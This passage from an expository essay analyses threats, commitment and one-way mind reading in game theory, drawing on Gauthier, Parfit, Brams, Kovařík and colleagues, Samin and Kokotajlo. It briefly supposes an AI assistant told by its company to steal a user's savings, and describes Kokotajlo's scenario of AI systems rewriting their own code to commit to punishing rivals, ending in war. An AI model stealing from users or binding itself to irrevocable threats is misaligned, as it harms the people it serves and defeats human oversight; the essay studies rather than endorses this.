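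Lewis also asks how to judge someone who has formed such an intention. In his view, if a missile officer had to become willing to massacre innocent people to protect his country, he was right to become willing but would be wrong to fire. Lewis calls him a strange mixture of good and evil, and sees no need for a single overall judgment of him. Kavka's self-corrupting agent can be good first and evil later, but Lewis thinks the two would more likely be present together all along.

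### Why Gauthier changed his mind about threats

Ten years later, Gauthier abandoned part of his argument. In *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier, 1994), he still thinks you should drink the toxin. You would do even better to form the intention and then not drink, but you cannot choose both together. The best plan you can choose is to intend to drink and then drink, which leaves you with a million dollars and a day's illness. Gauthier therefore proposes that it is rational to carry out a commitment if doing so leaves you better off than if you had never made it.

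Threats usually fail this test. In Gauthier's example, two farmers maintain a lane together. One proposes to stop helping, and the other threatens to let the lane fall into disrepair if he does. If the threat fails and the second farmer carries it out, he ends up with a ruined lane. If he had made no threat, he would have maintained the lane alone, which he prefers. The same is true in the running example, where the threatener ends up at −9 if it punishes but would have been at −6 if it had made no threat. A threatener that follows Gauthier's 1994 rule therefore does nothing after the transgression. It can foresee this, so it cannot sincerely make the threat.

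The rule treats promises and threats differently because you usually have to keep a promise after receiving something in return for it, whereas you have to carry out a threat only when it has failed. Gauthier concedes that if his new account is correct, his earlier defence of deterrence was mistaken. MacIntosh reads the 1994 theory as permitting only assurances.

However, a standing commitment that covers several encounters could pass Gauthier's test. If the commitment prevents one transgression but not a second, a threatener that punishes the second ends at −9, whereas without the commitment it would have suffered both and ended at −12. By this test it should punish, even though punishing leaves it 3 worse off from that point and it keeps the earlier benefit either way.

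### Parfit's threat-fulfiller and threat-ignorer

Derek Parfit thought that past benefits were no reason to carry on with a disposition that had become disastrous. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), he returns to an example he first used against Gauthier in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people on a desert island can see each other's dispositions. One becomes a threat-fulfiller, hoping to enslave the other by regularly threatening to set off a bomb. The other's only defence is to become a threat-ignorer, so that threatening him is pointless. Then, in a momentary lapse, the threat-fulfiller threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut.

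Becoming a threat-ignorer was reasonable, but ignoring this threat means death. Gauthier once accepted that ignoring it would still be rational. He later said that people need not stick to a disposition once they know that it has failed to make their lives go better. Parfit replies with a case in which the disposition had earlier saved the threat-ignorer's life. It has then done him more good than harm, so Gauthier's revised view still implies that the threat-ignorer should refuse to hand over the coconut, even if a rescue party has just landed on the beach.

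Parfit himself thinks it can be rational to make yourself disposed to act irrationally. He takes another example from Schelling, in which a robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber, seeing this, realises that threats will no longer work. Taking the drug is rational. But while drugged, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier's view implies that this is rational too, because it results from a useful disposition.

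Gauthier also argued that his theory was better for people to believe, since it would help them form useful intentions. He originally started from the ordinary self-interest theory, which judges each act by its expected benefit, and argued that this theory recommends believing his own. Parfit reports the philosopher Shelly Kagan's objection that the two theories are incompatible. If the ordinary theory is true, Gauthier's is false, and if the ordinary theory is false, it doesn't matter what it recommends.

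Lewis and Parfit have the stronger argument. A disposition can be worth having even though acting on it is a mistake, and the threatener is still worse off at −9 than at −6 even if we call the act rational. The threatener also still has a practical problem, because someone who expects punishment to be a mistake may not be able to simply decide to inflict it. Parfit accepts that such a person might need drugs, hypnosis or some other indirect method. He adds that coming to believe Gauthier's theory because it is useful might be just as hard.

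### Intentions, dispositions and mechanisms

The target of a threat wants to know what the threatener will do after a transgression. Kavka's billionaire, by contrast, pays someone for intending at midnight to drink a toxin the next day, and doesn't care whether they drink it.

An intention is a plan that the threatener can revise. Suppose the target is certain that the threatener now intends to punish, but sees a 70 per cent chance that the threatener will change its mind after a transgression. The probability of punishment is then 30 per cent, below the 40 per cent needed to deter, so the target transgresses. If the chance of a change of mind were 50 per cent, the target would refrain. A sincere intention can therefore deter if the threatener tends to stick to its plans. But if the target can foresee that the threatener will stop to compare −9 with −6, the intention does little to deter.

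An intention to punish is more convincing if the threatener will still have reasons to carry it out after the transgression, and Lewis thinks nuclear deterrence is like this. After an attack, nobody in command could know that a counterattack was useless, since it might destroy unfired weapons or stop the war. Commanders can therefore sincerely intend to retaliate if it seems right at the time, and not otherwise. Lewis thinks this is frightening enough to deter. For the same to hold in the running example, the threatener would have to be unsure whether punishing would hurt or benefit it. A plan to punish only if it proved worthwhile would then deter the target, provided the target thought there was a better than 40 per cent chance of that after a transgression. Lewis adds that a country can threaten worse than it intends because its enemy does not know its intentions. Against a mind reader,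 it would lose that extra deterrence.

A fixed disposition is a trait that makes the threatener punish and that the threatener cannot change in time, such as a violent temper or the values instilled by Kavka's re-education programme. It can convince a mind reader even if acting on it would be irrational. But the target has to check both that the disposition exists and that it will last. Parfit points out that a trustworthy person could gain by becoming self-interested just long enough to break a promise. Similarly, a vengeful threatener could gain by becoming calm for a moment after a transgression. If it knows how to do that, its present vengefulness is little guarantee that it will punish.

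A mechanism outside the threatener's mind works whatever the threatener later wants. Gauthier imagines one for the toxin puzzle, in which straps hold you to a couch overnight and a timed lock releases the toxin into your mouth in the morning. If a million dollars would justify that, he argues, it would be better simply to decide to drink and avoid the uncomfortable night. But you might abandon that decision in the morning, when the straps would still hold you. The game theorists Steven Brams and Marc Kilgour make a related criticism of Gauthier's 1984 calculation, which they think is sensible only if precommitments ensure that the threatener will carry out the threat.

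If a machine would carry out the punishment, the target mainly needs to inspect the machine to judge the threat. Reading the threatener's mind could reveal a hidden off switch, or show that the machine is a fake, but only if the threatener knows. If the threatener sincerely believes that a broken machine works, the target will find that belief and may be deterred by a threat that nobody can carry out.

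## Can reading the other side's mind be a disadvantage?

A target that can read the threatener's mind sometimes ends up worse off than one that cannot. This can happen when threateners choose their dispositions and have no bond or machine with which to prove a commitment. If their dispositions are fixed, reading them does the target no harm. In the running example, a target that cannot read minds cannot tell whether the threatener has committed, so the threatener gains nothing by committing. The threatener bluffs, and the target transgresses and gets 4. If the threatener knows that the target reads minds perfectly, it commits instead. The target sees that it would be punished, so it refrains and gets 0, which is 4 less than if it could not read minds. In the extortion example, mind reading lowers the target's payoff from 0 to −4, because the target pays a demand it would otherwise have refused.

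### Brams's paradox of omniscience

Steven Brams described the problem in 1983 in *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, as part of a study of games between an ordinary person and a superior being who foresees the person's choices. His main example is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. The ordinal payoffs rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst) without measuring how much a driver prefers one to another. The mind reader's rank is listed first.

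| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Mind reader swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Mind reader goes straight | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Neither driver has a dominant strategy, meaning one that is better whatever the other driver does. But the ordinary driver can work out how the mind reader will respond to each of her choices. If she swerves, the mind reader will foresee it and go straight, and her payoff will be 2. If she goes straight, the mind reader will foresee it and swerve to avoid a crash, and her payoff will be 4. She therefore goes straight, and the mind reader can do no better than swerve.

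Mind reading is a disadvantage only if the ordinary driver knows about the mind reader's ability. If she doesn't, foresight can only help the mind reader, who goes straight when she is about to swerve and swerves when she isn't.

Brams looked for the same pattern in all 78 games of this size. According to *Theory of Moves*, a Macmillan Learning textbook chapter, these are all the games in which two players with two strategies each strictly rank the four outcomes, counting games that differ only by swapping players or strategies as one. Brams found six, including Chicken, in which the ordinary player can use the other's omniscience to get their own best outcome while the omniscient player gets something worse. Both players rank the same outcome first in 21 of the 78 games, so the six make up about a tenth of the 57 in which they disagree about the best outcome.

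In two further games, the omniscient player gets its second-worst outcome and the ordinary player gets their second-best, although another outcome would be better for both. If the ordinary player made the choice that leads to that outcome, the omniscient player would foresee it and switch to something even better for itself and much worse for the ordinary player. The omniscient player has no way to promise not to do this, so the ordinary player avoids that choice.

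In *Superior Beings*, the book that contains the chapter, Brams calls results of this kind conceptual guides rather than scientific findings. A count of game types doesn't show how often real conflicts take these forms.

Brams avoids this problem by letting the players keep moving. In his theory of moves, play starts in one cell of the table, either player may switch strategy, and the two then take turns until one declines to switch. Only the payoffs in the final cell count. Suppose the ordinary driver starts by going straight while the mind reader swerves. The mind reader can then go straight too, which puts both at 1. The ordinary driver then prefers to swerve and get 2. The mind reader stops there with 4, so the ordinary driver's aggressive opening has backfired.

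If both start by swerving, neither wants to switch. A mind reader who switched to going straight would prompt the other driver to do the same, and would then have to swerve and accept a payoff of 2. Swerving is therefore at least as good an opening as going straight for either driver, whatever the other does, and the ordinary driver cannot exploit the mind reader's foresight. Brams calls the result, 3 for each, a nonmyopic equilibrium, because it is stable for players who think several moves ahead. In the other five games, the final outcome depends on who moves first. He also describes a second paradox of omniscience, which affects six games and which sequential moves may not resolve.

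This escape requires the players to pass through the worst outcome unharmed. They can do so under Macmillan Learning's rules because players receive payoffs only from the state in which play ends. That assumption might suit a diplomatic dispute in which both governments take a hard line for a week and then one backs down, but it doesn't suit two cars that have already collided or a threatener whose punishment has destroyed something.

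Jeff Jordan (2023) disagrees with Brams, arguing in *Game theory and omniscience* that the paradox has no resolution in normal games, which don't allow this exchange of moves. Both can be right if Brams changed the game instead of resolving the paradox within it, which seems the better description. Jordan also gives a case where omniscience helps, which he calls the paradox of altruism. Players who each try to do the best for the others make everyone worse off, a mistake an omniscient player could not make.

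### Why being readable resembles moving first

In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a move and the other, the follower, responds. The game is named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who analysed such games in 1934. In Chicken, the ordinary driver can act as the leader even if she doesn't physically move before the mind reader does. She knows that the mind reader's response will depend on her choice, so she can consider the response to each of her options before choosing. Whether reading minds is an advantage then depends on whether it is better to lead or to follow in that particular game.

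Open's *Playing with God*, a review of a later book by Brams, doubts that game theory can handle an omniscient player. Game theorists usually assume common knowledge, so that each player knows what the other knows, and omniscience appears to violate this. The Stackelberg model avoids the problem because both players know the rules, including who can read whom, and the mind reader's only additional information is the other player's choice.

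Kovařík and colleagues use the Commitment Game to show how a reader can lose. Row's payoff comes first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose first that neither player can read the other. Column does better with Left whatever Row does, getting 3 instead of 2 if Row plays Up and 1 instead of 0 if Row plays Down. Row can work out that Column will play Left, so Row plays Down and gets 2, while Column gets 1.

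Now suppose Row can simulate Column perfectly before choosing, without reducing its own payoff. If Column picks Left, Row will respond with Down and Column will get 1. If Column picks Right, Row will respond with Up, since 1 is better than 0, and Column will get 2. Column therefore picks Right, and Row gets 1 instead of 2. Right was a poor choice when Row couldn't see it, but is now a good one because Row will see it and give way.

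The original outcome is still possible when simulation is free. If Column is sure that Row will play Down without simulating, Column still prefers Left, and Row then gains nothing by simulating. But if there is any chance that Column might pick Right by mistake, Row does better to simulate, and once Row simulates, Column does better to pick Right on purpose. If someone paid Row to simulate, Row would always do so, and only the worse outcome would remain.

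The new outcome changes little if simulating slightly lowers Row's payoff. If each simulation lowers it by 0.1, then in one equilibrium Row simulates half the time and otherwise plays Up, while Column picks Left 5 per cent of the time. Row then gets 0.95 on average and Column gets 2.

The running example works in much the same way, with a commitment to punish in the place of Right.

### Which games reward the reader?

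Kovařík and colleagues prove that only the reader can gain from simulation in a zero-sum game, where whatever one player wins the other loses. In one of their examples, each player picks a number. If the numbers match, the second player pays the first 1, and otherwise the first pays the second 1. With ten numbers to choose from, the first player loses 0.8 on average. If it can simulate the second player for free, it wins 1 every time. The readable player can't exploit its position here, because a threat of this kind needs an outcome that both sides want to avoid, and a zero-sum game has none.

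Both players can gain from simulation when the only obstacle between them is that the reader can't trust the other. Alice has this problem with Bobble, the company that might have told its AI assistant to steal her savings. When simulation costs $7,000, the equilibrium in which they do business leaves Alice $16,250 and Bobble $25,000 better off on average than if she walked away. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in games of this type, sufficiently cheap simulation always creates an equilibrium better for both players than any they had without it.

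Some conflicts fall in between. In the game economists call Battle of the Sexes, two people want to meet but prefer different places. Suppose each gets 2 for meeting at their own favourite place, 1 for meeting at the other's and nothing for failing to meet. If neither can predict the other, in one equilibrium each goes to their own favourite two-thirds of the time. They often miss each other, and each gets only 2/3 on average. A player who can read the other's mind could follow the other and get 1, which is better than 2/3 but less than the 2 they would get if the other followed them.

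Kovařík and colleagues treat Chicken similarly, saying that games of this sort generally have a randomised equilibrium that is worse for both players than either of the settled ones. That isn't true of Chicken as Brams ranks the outcomes. A driver who swerves gets the outcome ranked 3 or the one ranked 2, so a driver in the randomised equilibrium can expect something better than the outcome ranked 2. The mind reader gets only the outcome ranked 2, and so does no better than in any of the equilibria possible without mind reading.

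Reading can also harm both players. Kovařík and colleagues imagine someone who proposes a business partnership worth 100 to each partner. The other partner would keep their share in an account protected by a four-letter password. If the proposer guessed the password, the proposer would get 200 and the other partner −10, but a wrong guess would put the proposer in jail, with a payoff of −999. There are 456,976 possible passwords, so a guess would almost certainly fail, and the partnership is safe. But if the proposer can easily simulate the other partner's choice of password, the proposer can steal the money. The other partner foresees this and turns down the partnership, so neither gets the 100.

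In all these results, the simulator best-responds to what it learns. Kovařík and colleagues assume this to keep the analysis simple, and acknowledge that it limits how widely the results apply. Under this assumption, the reader never carries out a threat that would lower its own payoff. In the Commitment Game, Row could in principle commit to playing Down whatever the simulation shows. Column would then get 1 from Left and 0 from Right, so it would pick Left and Row would get 2. If Column picked Right anyway, Row would get 0 when it could have had 1. Reading hurts Row only because Column can count on Row to avoid that loss, and a firm policy of refusing to give in might change this.

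### Reading the odds but not the outcome

The 2023 analysis also assumes that a simulation shows exactly what the other player will do, even if that player decides at random. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies a weaker kind of reading, which shows only the probability of each choice. In rock-paper-scissors against a robot that picks each option a third of the time, knowing the probabilities doesn't help, but a reader who can predict the robot's random numbers wins every game.

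A weaker form of mind-reading, which reveals only how likely the other side is to cooperate, can remove the benefit that simulation brings to trust games. In the 2024 example, Alice can lend $100,000 to Bob, whose robot will handle the money. If the robot cooperates, each gains $20,000. If it defects, Bob takes Alice's $100,000. Alice can pay $2,000 to learn how likely the robot is to cooperate. Bob realises that she will still lend if that chance is only 99 per cent, so he can keep lowering it to about 83 per cent, where her expected gain from lending falls to zero. But then she can't recover her $2,000, so she doesn't pay to look. Without that check, Bob's robot might as well always defect, so Alice refuses to lend.

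Having a good alternative to the full loan protects Alice. Suppose she can also lend under a safer arrangement, which earns each of them $10,000 if the robot cooperates and loses her only $25,000 if it defects. Bob prefers the full loan, so he has to keep the rate of cooperation above about 88 per cent to stop her from choosing the safer arrangement. At that rate, the full loan earns her almost $6,000 on average, which more than covers the cost of looking.

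The same reasoning applies to Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance. In the running example, suppose the threatener sets up a device that punishes a transgression with a certain probability. If the target can read this probability without effort, anything above 40 per cent deters it. The threatener has no reason to go much higher, because a lower risk leaves it better off if the target transgresses anyway. At 41 per cent, transgressing is worth −0.1 to the target and refraining is worth 0, so reading the device saves it only 0.1. If the effort of looking outweighs that, the target won't look. If it then transgresses, the threatener does better to remove the device altogether. So a threat that would have worked if reading were effortless fails when reading takes even modest effort.

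Kovařík and colleagues prove that reading the probabilities cannot help in any game where the readable player observes the reader's action before choosing its own. A threatener is in that position, because it punishes only after seeing what the target has done.

A target that could also predict the device's random result would be harder to deter. With the risk at 41 per cent, it would transgress in the 59 per cent of cases where it foresaw no punishment, and the threatener would lose about 3.5 on average. Against such a target, the threatener does better to make punishment certain. Leaving punishment to chance works only if the target can't predict the outcome, so a confrontation at sea that may escalate out of control is more suitable than random numbers that the target could compute in advance.

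Both sides are sometimes better off when the mind reading is weaker. The business partner with the savings account could choose a password at random. A proposer who learned only the probability of each password would still not know which one was chosen, so the partnership could go ahead.

### Claiming nine out of ten

An example from decision theory shows how much a player whose mind can be read might take. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, quotes it from a 2015 paper by Soares and Fallenstein, who took the game from Slepnev. A human and an AI agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, neither receives anything. The agent can simulate the human perfectly. It follows updateless decision theory, which means it acts on the policy it would have chosen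 before learning about its situation.

The human doesn't understand this theory but has heard that the agent is a very good predictor. She reasons that if she writes 9, the agent will foresee it and write 1, so she writes 9, and the agent does write 1. Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that greater predictive power can harm an agent. A commenter on the post notes that the human would get the same result by writing 9, showing it to the other player and leaving the room, which is what a Stackelberg leader does.

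The human does need to be right that the agent will give way. Decision theorists call puzzles of this kind agent-simulates-predictor problems, because the weaker player works out what the stronger one will do, even though the stronger one is supposed to be the predictor. In this example, a general belief about the agent is enough, and the human doesn't need to simulate it in detail.

An agent that predicts imperfectly can still be at a disadvantage. Suppose the human can claim either 9 or an even split of 5. If the agent mistakes a claim of 9 for a claim of 5, it writes 5 itself and the human gets nothing. Claiming 9 is therefore worth 9 times the agent's accuracy, while claiming 5 always yields 5, so the larger claim is better once accuracy exceeds 5/9, or about 56 per cent. Claiming 6 is better than claiming 5 only if accuracy exceeds about 83 per cent, so a fallible predictor is more exposed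 to greedy demands than to moderate ones.

### Can the reader escape?

A commenter suggests that the agent commit before it looks, by modifying itself to always write 9. If the human knows it has done so, she writes 1, which gets her $1 instead of nothing. But she can't read the agent's mind, so she needs other evidence that it is bound. Writing 9 gets her $9 if the agent is not bound, so she should write 1 only if she is more than 8/9 sure that it is bound. If she is less sure and the agent is bound, both write 9 and get nothing.

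The agent also has to commit without first reading the human's mind to see whether she will give way, even though the commitment is disastrous if she won't. If it commits only after seeing that she will give way, it has again let her decide the outcome. A human who is stubborn enough, and knows that the agent will check, then gets her 9 dollars.

Declining to simulate is also difficult, because Row has to convince Column that it won't do it. In the Commitment Game, Row would like to announce that it will play Down without simulating, but Column has little reason to believe this when simulating carries no penalty, because it can only help Row once Column has chosen. A penalty makes the announcement more convincing. If simulating lowers Row's payoff by 0.1, Row prefers to play Down without simulating unless it thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that Column has picked Right. If the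 penalty is more than 2/3, simulating is never worthwhile, and the only equilibrium is the original one, in which Row gets 2. Row therefore has a reason to increase its own penalty for simulating, or to destroy the simulator where Column can see.

A target that gives up mind reading also loses the ability to expose bluffs. If a fifth of threateners are committed by temperament and will stay that way, giving up a 90 per cent accurate reading lowers the target's payoff from 2.76 to 2. Giving it up is worthwhile only if threateners would otherwise respond to the reading by committing. The target must also give it up before they commit, because an irrevocably committed threatener will punish a target that cannot see the commitment. Limiting mind reading only partly may sometimes be best. Kovařík and colleagues construct a game in which the players can gain only if simulation carries a penalty,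 but not a prohibitive one.

The reader could instead keep its ability secret. This is the most attractive option while the secret lasts, since the reader keeps the benefit of reading and gives the other side no reason to commit. But a suspicion can be enough to make the other side commit. In the running example, a threatener that would otherwise deter no one is better off committing once it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the target can read its mind.

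Using the ability also tends to reveal it. Suppose a target faces ten threateners, half of them bluffing, and defies exactly the five bluffers. Someone who tossed a coin for each decision would do this about once in a thousand attempts. To avoid suspicion, the target would have to obey some bluffers, losing 4 each time, or defy some committed threateners, losing 6 each time. Brams says in the preface to *Superior Beings* that a superior being may sometimes benefit from acting arbitrarily to obscure its choices. Secrecy would be even harder for an AI developer, because it is common knowledge that developers can run copies of their own models.

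## Can a target defeat threats by a policy of ignoring them?

Schelling observed that there is little point in threatening someone who can't hear the threat or can't give in to it. *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, an online review of his book, quotes two of his examples. A firm that hires an agency to collect its debts no longer hears the debtors' pleas and threats. A severe and certain penalty for paying blackmail can protect potential victims.

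The penalty works by changing the target's best reply. Suppose an extortioner demands 5, a little more than in the earlier example, and is committed to punishing a refusal. The punishment again lowers the target's payoff by 10 and the extortioner's by 3, so the target does better to pay. If a law fined the target more than 5 for paying, the target would do better to refuse, and an extortioner who knew about the law would have no reason to make the threat.

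A target that reads minds will find it harder to avoid learning of a threat. It would learn of the threat even if the threatener said nothing, so it can't plausibly claim not to have noticed. It can still decide in advance to ignore threats, like the threat-ignorer on Parfit's island. If the policy works, the threat no longer affects what the target does.

### How often can the target give way?

A committed extortioner gains 5 if the target pays and loses 3 if the target refuses. If the target pays with probability *y*, the extortioner expects 5*y* − 3(1 − *y*), which is positive only when *y* is above 3/8. The target therefore doesn't have to refuse every time. If it pays slightly less than 3/8 of the time, the extortioner does better by making no threat.

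Mikhail Samin, in the forum post *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, recommends a policy of this kind.

| Target's policy | Committed extortioner expects | Target expects after a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | 5 | −5 |
| Pay 37 per cent of the time | −0.04 | −8.15 |
| Never pay | −3 | −10 |

Extortion is unprofitable whether the target pays 37 per cent of the time or never pays, but a target that sometimes pays suffers less if someone threatens it anyway. In general, extortion is unprofitable when the target's probability of paying is below a limit, which is the extortioner's loss from punishing divided by the sum of that loss and the amount demanded. If the extortioner loses 3 by punishing, the limit is 3/4 for a demand of 1 and 1/4 for a demand of 9, so the target pays less often when the demand is larger.

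Samin takes the idea from *planecrash*, a work of fiction by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, which applies it to the ultimatum game. If a proposer offers you $4 out of $10 and you think an even split is fair, you accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than the $5 a fair offer would have brought. Samin also applies the idea to a game of Chicken in which a driver gets 5 for going straight while the other swerves and −100 for a crash, and the fair result is 2 each. Against a driver committed to going straight, Samin would swerve 97 per cent of the time. This keeps the other driver's expected payoff below 2, and the two crash 3 per cent of the time, instead of every time as they would if Samin never swerved.

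The target needs to know something about the extortioner's payoffs to do this. If punishing actually lowered the extortioner's payoff by only 2, the limit would be 2/7, and a target that paid 37 per cent of the time would give the extortioner an average profit of 0.59. Samin advises a target that knows nothing about the payoffs to refuse outright.

Repeated demands cause more trouble, because an extortioner could ask again after a refusal before punishing. If each demand had an independent 37 per cent chance of success, two demands would get the money 60 per cent of the time, for an expected profit of about 1.8. The target can prevent this by deciding once for the whole encounter. Commenters on Samin's post object that the other side in a negotiation may improve its offer for honest reasons, such as new information about what the goods are worth, and that the target may be unable to tell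 this from a tactic.

Bluffers lose nothing when the target refuses, so if the target can't tell them from committed extortioners, any willingness to pay makes bluffing profitable. A target that reads minds perfectly can pay committed extortioners 37 per cent of the time and never pay bluffers. A reader with 90 per cent accuracy would still pay bluffers 3.7 per cent of the time, which gives each of them about 0.19 on average. A reader who makes mistakes can remove the incentive to bluff only by refusing everyone.

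### Can the threatener see the policy?

So far, the extortioner has known how often the target pays. If only the target can read minds, the extortioner has to guess from what it knows about targets in general. If it thinks 60 per cent of them would pay, it expects a profit of 1.8 from a committed threat, so it threatens everyone. A target that refuses then loses 10, compared with 5 for one that pays. Refusing doesn't prevent the threat, because the extortioner doesn't know the target's policy when it commits.

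If the extortioner thinks only 30 per cent of targets would pay, it expects to lose 0.6 and threatens nobody. The targets that would have paid then benefit as much as those that would have refused. Refusing is like contributing to a public good, since each refuser makes extortion less attractive but bears the punishment alone.

This changes if the extortioner has some ability to read the target. Suppose it reads a target correctly with probability *d* and threatens only those it reads as payers. A refuser then faces a threat with probability 1 − *d* and loses 10 if threatened, while a payer faces one with probability *d* and loses 5. Refusing is better when 10(1 − *d*) < 5*d*, which means *d* must exceed 2/3. A refuser therefore benefits when the extortioner reads it more accurately.

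A target's track record can partly replace reading its mind. *Factors of extortion scenarios* says the strongest reputational effect on the target is that giving in encourages other extortioners. In the example, one refusal leaves the target 5 worse off than giving in would, but each later threat it prevents saves the 5 the target would have paid, so preventing one threat makes up for the loss. However, the extortioner may also be building a reputation.

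The target could also let others inspect it. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that agents who make commitments conditional on each other's commitments must reveal their strategies or even their source code, which may be impractical. A target used to reading others without being read would have to give up that privacy, at least for its policy on threats.

### Functional decision theory and blackmail

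Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares developed functional decision theory, under which it can be rational for a target to refuse even after receiving a threat. Under the more usual causal decision theory, an agent compares what each option will cause from now on. Once a committed extortioner has made its demand, paying gives −5 and refusing gives −10, so a causal decision theorist pays.

Under functional decision theory, the agent instead asks what would happen if its decision procedure gave one answer or another, including how anyone who predicted that answer would respond. Suppose the extortioner predicts perfectly and threatens only agents that will pay. If the answer is to pay, the agent is threatened and ends at −5, whereas if it is to refuse, no threat arrives and the agent ends at 0. The agent therefore refuses, and it needs no bond or machine to make it do so, because it regards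 refusal as rational at the moment of choosing. This is close to Gauthier's early view that it is rational to act on an intention worth having.

Functional decision theory doesn't recommend refusal in every case. Samin says that an agent following it would swerve to avoid a natural boulder, because its willingness to swerve doesn't cause more boulders to roll towards it. By the same reasoning, it would pay if the threat would have come whatever its policy was. This is a problem for a target whose mind nobody can read, because the theory then recommends refusal only if the extortioner could predict the target's answer in some other way, such as by knowing what kind of agent the target is. Otherwise the answer had no influence on the threat, and the theory recommends paying.

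The main difficulty is therefore threateners who commit themselves regardless of the response. Suppose a share *k* of extortioners threaten every target and punish those that refuse, while the rest threaten only targets that pay. A target that always pays loses 5. One that always refuses loses 10 when punished, or 10*k* on average, so refusing is better if *k* is below one half. If the punishment were 1,000 instead of 10, refusing would be better only if fewer than one extortioner in 200 threatened every target. Refusing may therefore be reckless when the threat is catastrophic, even if it makes sense against ordinary blackmail.

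A commenter on Samin's post points out that agents would have an incentive to make themselves resemble boulders. Samin replies that his agents would still refuse to give way to anyone who had become unresponsive in the hope that others would yield, and would swerve only for boulders that nobody had sent for that purpose. A mind reader who followed this rule would have to find out why a threatener became committed, because reading its present disposition would show only that it will punish.

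Another commenter argues that the target and the threatener face the same choice. Each can use a strategy that depends on the other's, such as "pay if the threatener is committed", or one that doesn't, such as "never pay" or "always punish". Any reason the target has to make itself unresponsive also applies to the threatener, so the argument for refusal isn't enough to establish who will give way. The commenter accepts that some factors, such as cooperation among targets, may make a world without threats more likely, but thinks that others could make it less likely.

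One-way mind reading affects which side adjusts to the other's policy. If only the target can read minds, the threatener can't adjust to the target's policy, and the target, knowing that the threatener is committed, is tempted to adjust its own. If only the threatener can read minds, the target has the advantage, because the threatener can see the target's policy of refusal before committing to a threat.

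The case for refusal also lacks a mathematical foundation. One commenter asked Samin for a formal version of the theory from which his results would follow, and another commenter recalled Yudkowsky calling this an open problem.

### Which demands are threats?

A policy of ignoring threats needs a definition of a threat. One of Samin's commenters gives the example of a bank that warns it will repossess your house unless you pay the mortgage. The bank would benefit from repossessing it, so if you ignore the warning, you lose the house. The commenter suggests that a statement is a threat only if carrying it out would leave the speaker worse off than saying nothing. The arithmetic supports this definition, because no rate of refusal can discourage an extortioner that gains from punishing.

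Many deterrent threats also meet that definition, though. The one in the running deterrence example does, since punishing leaves the threatener worse off than making no threat. A target that ignored all threats would ignore this one and transgress. Samin comes close to accepting this. He thinks it makes sense to imprison criminals to stop them from committing more crimes, but he expects a punishment that exists only to deter would not work on smarter agents. A commenter replies that the state would still have good reason to punish a clever lawbreaker, because other people are watching.

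A policy of refusal can look like a threat too. In the ultimatum game, someone who announces that they will reject any offer below half is prepared to leave both players with nothing unless the other complies. Samin distinguishes refusal from threats by starting from a fair split and resisting only demands that exceed it. But people disagree about what is fair. Suppose a proposer wants to keep $6 of the $10, and the other player thinks the proposer deserves only $4. Under Samin's policy, the other player accepts slightly less than two-thirds of the time. This is better than never agreeing, but they still lose the whole $10 more than a third of the time, and each can blame the other.

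### Commitment races

If refusal works only when the threatener learns of it before committing, both sides have a reason to commit early. Kokotajlo (2019) suggests in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that an agent that chooses purely by expected consequences will threaten anyone who seems likely to give way, and will itself give way to credible threats unless it cares enough about its reputation. Whichever of two such agents commits first can therefore largely control what the other does.

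Kokotajlo uses "first" to refer to how much each agent has learned about the other when it commits, not to clock time. This matters because an agent can't give in to a commitment it hasn't found out about. The extortioner wants to commit before it learns that the target refuses, and the target wants to commit to refusing before it learns that the extortioner is committed. If both succeed, the target's payoff is −10 and the extortioner's is −3.

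In Kokotajlo's main example, two advanced AI systems each think about game theory for a while and then modify themselves to punish bullies severely. One counts any demand beyond the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other any demand beyond the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. These are two standard formulas for dividing the gains from a deal, and they can give different answers. When the systems meet many years later, each judges the other to be a bully under the definition it adopted, and their commitments force them into war.

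Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent systems may fail to see this coming, because the pressure to commit early pushes them to do so before they have thought enough. Both sides would benefit if both waited, but each does better by committing while the other is still learning. Costly fights and brutal threats are fairly rare among people today, but he argues that an AI system could bind itself by altering its code, and that some AI systems may be harder to retaliate against than people are. He considers this a serious possibility but isn't certain that it will be a big problem.

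A mind-reading target is at a disadvantage in such a race, as it was in Chicken, because it tends to learn of the threatener's commitment before making its own. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, proposed the obvious remedy, arguing that an agent can resist another's influence by making its own commitment before simulating the other agent. Within days, the post's author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposal might stop two slightly incompatible commitments from escalating into a disaster.

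A third party can sometimes defeat a threat that the target cannot. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) describes a three-player game in which one player can force another to comply by committing to a threat. If the third player has already committed to a response that would make the threat backfire, the first player does better not to make it. Again, this works only if the third player commits first.

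### When both sides can read each other

Much of the theory of conditional commitment assumes that reading is mutual. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces the theory to Nigel Howard's 1971 work, in which one player at a time could make their action depend on the other's. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium in which each player chooses a computer program instead of an action, and each program reads the other before acting.

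Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains how programs that can read each other's code can cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. A program called CliqueBot cooperates only if the other program is an exact copy of itself. Two copies cooperate, and if a player replaces one with a program that defects, the other copy defects too. But CliqueBot also defects against a program that behaves identically and differs only in its formatting.

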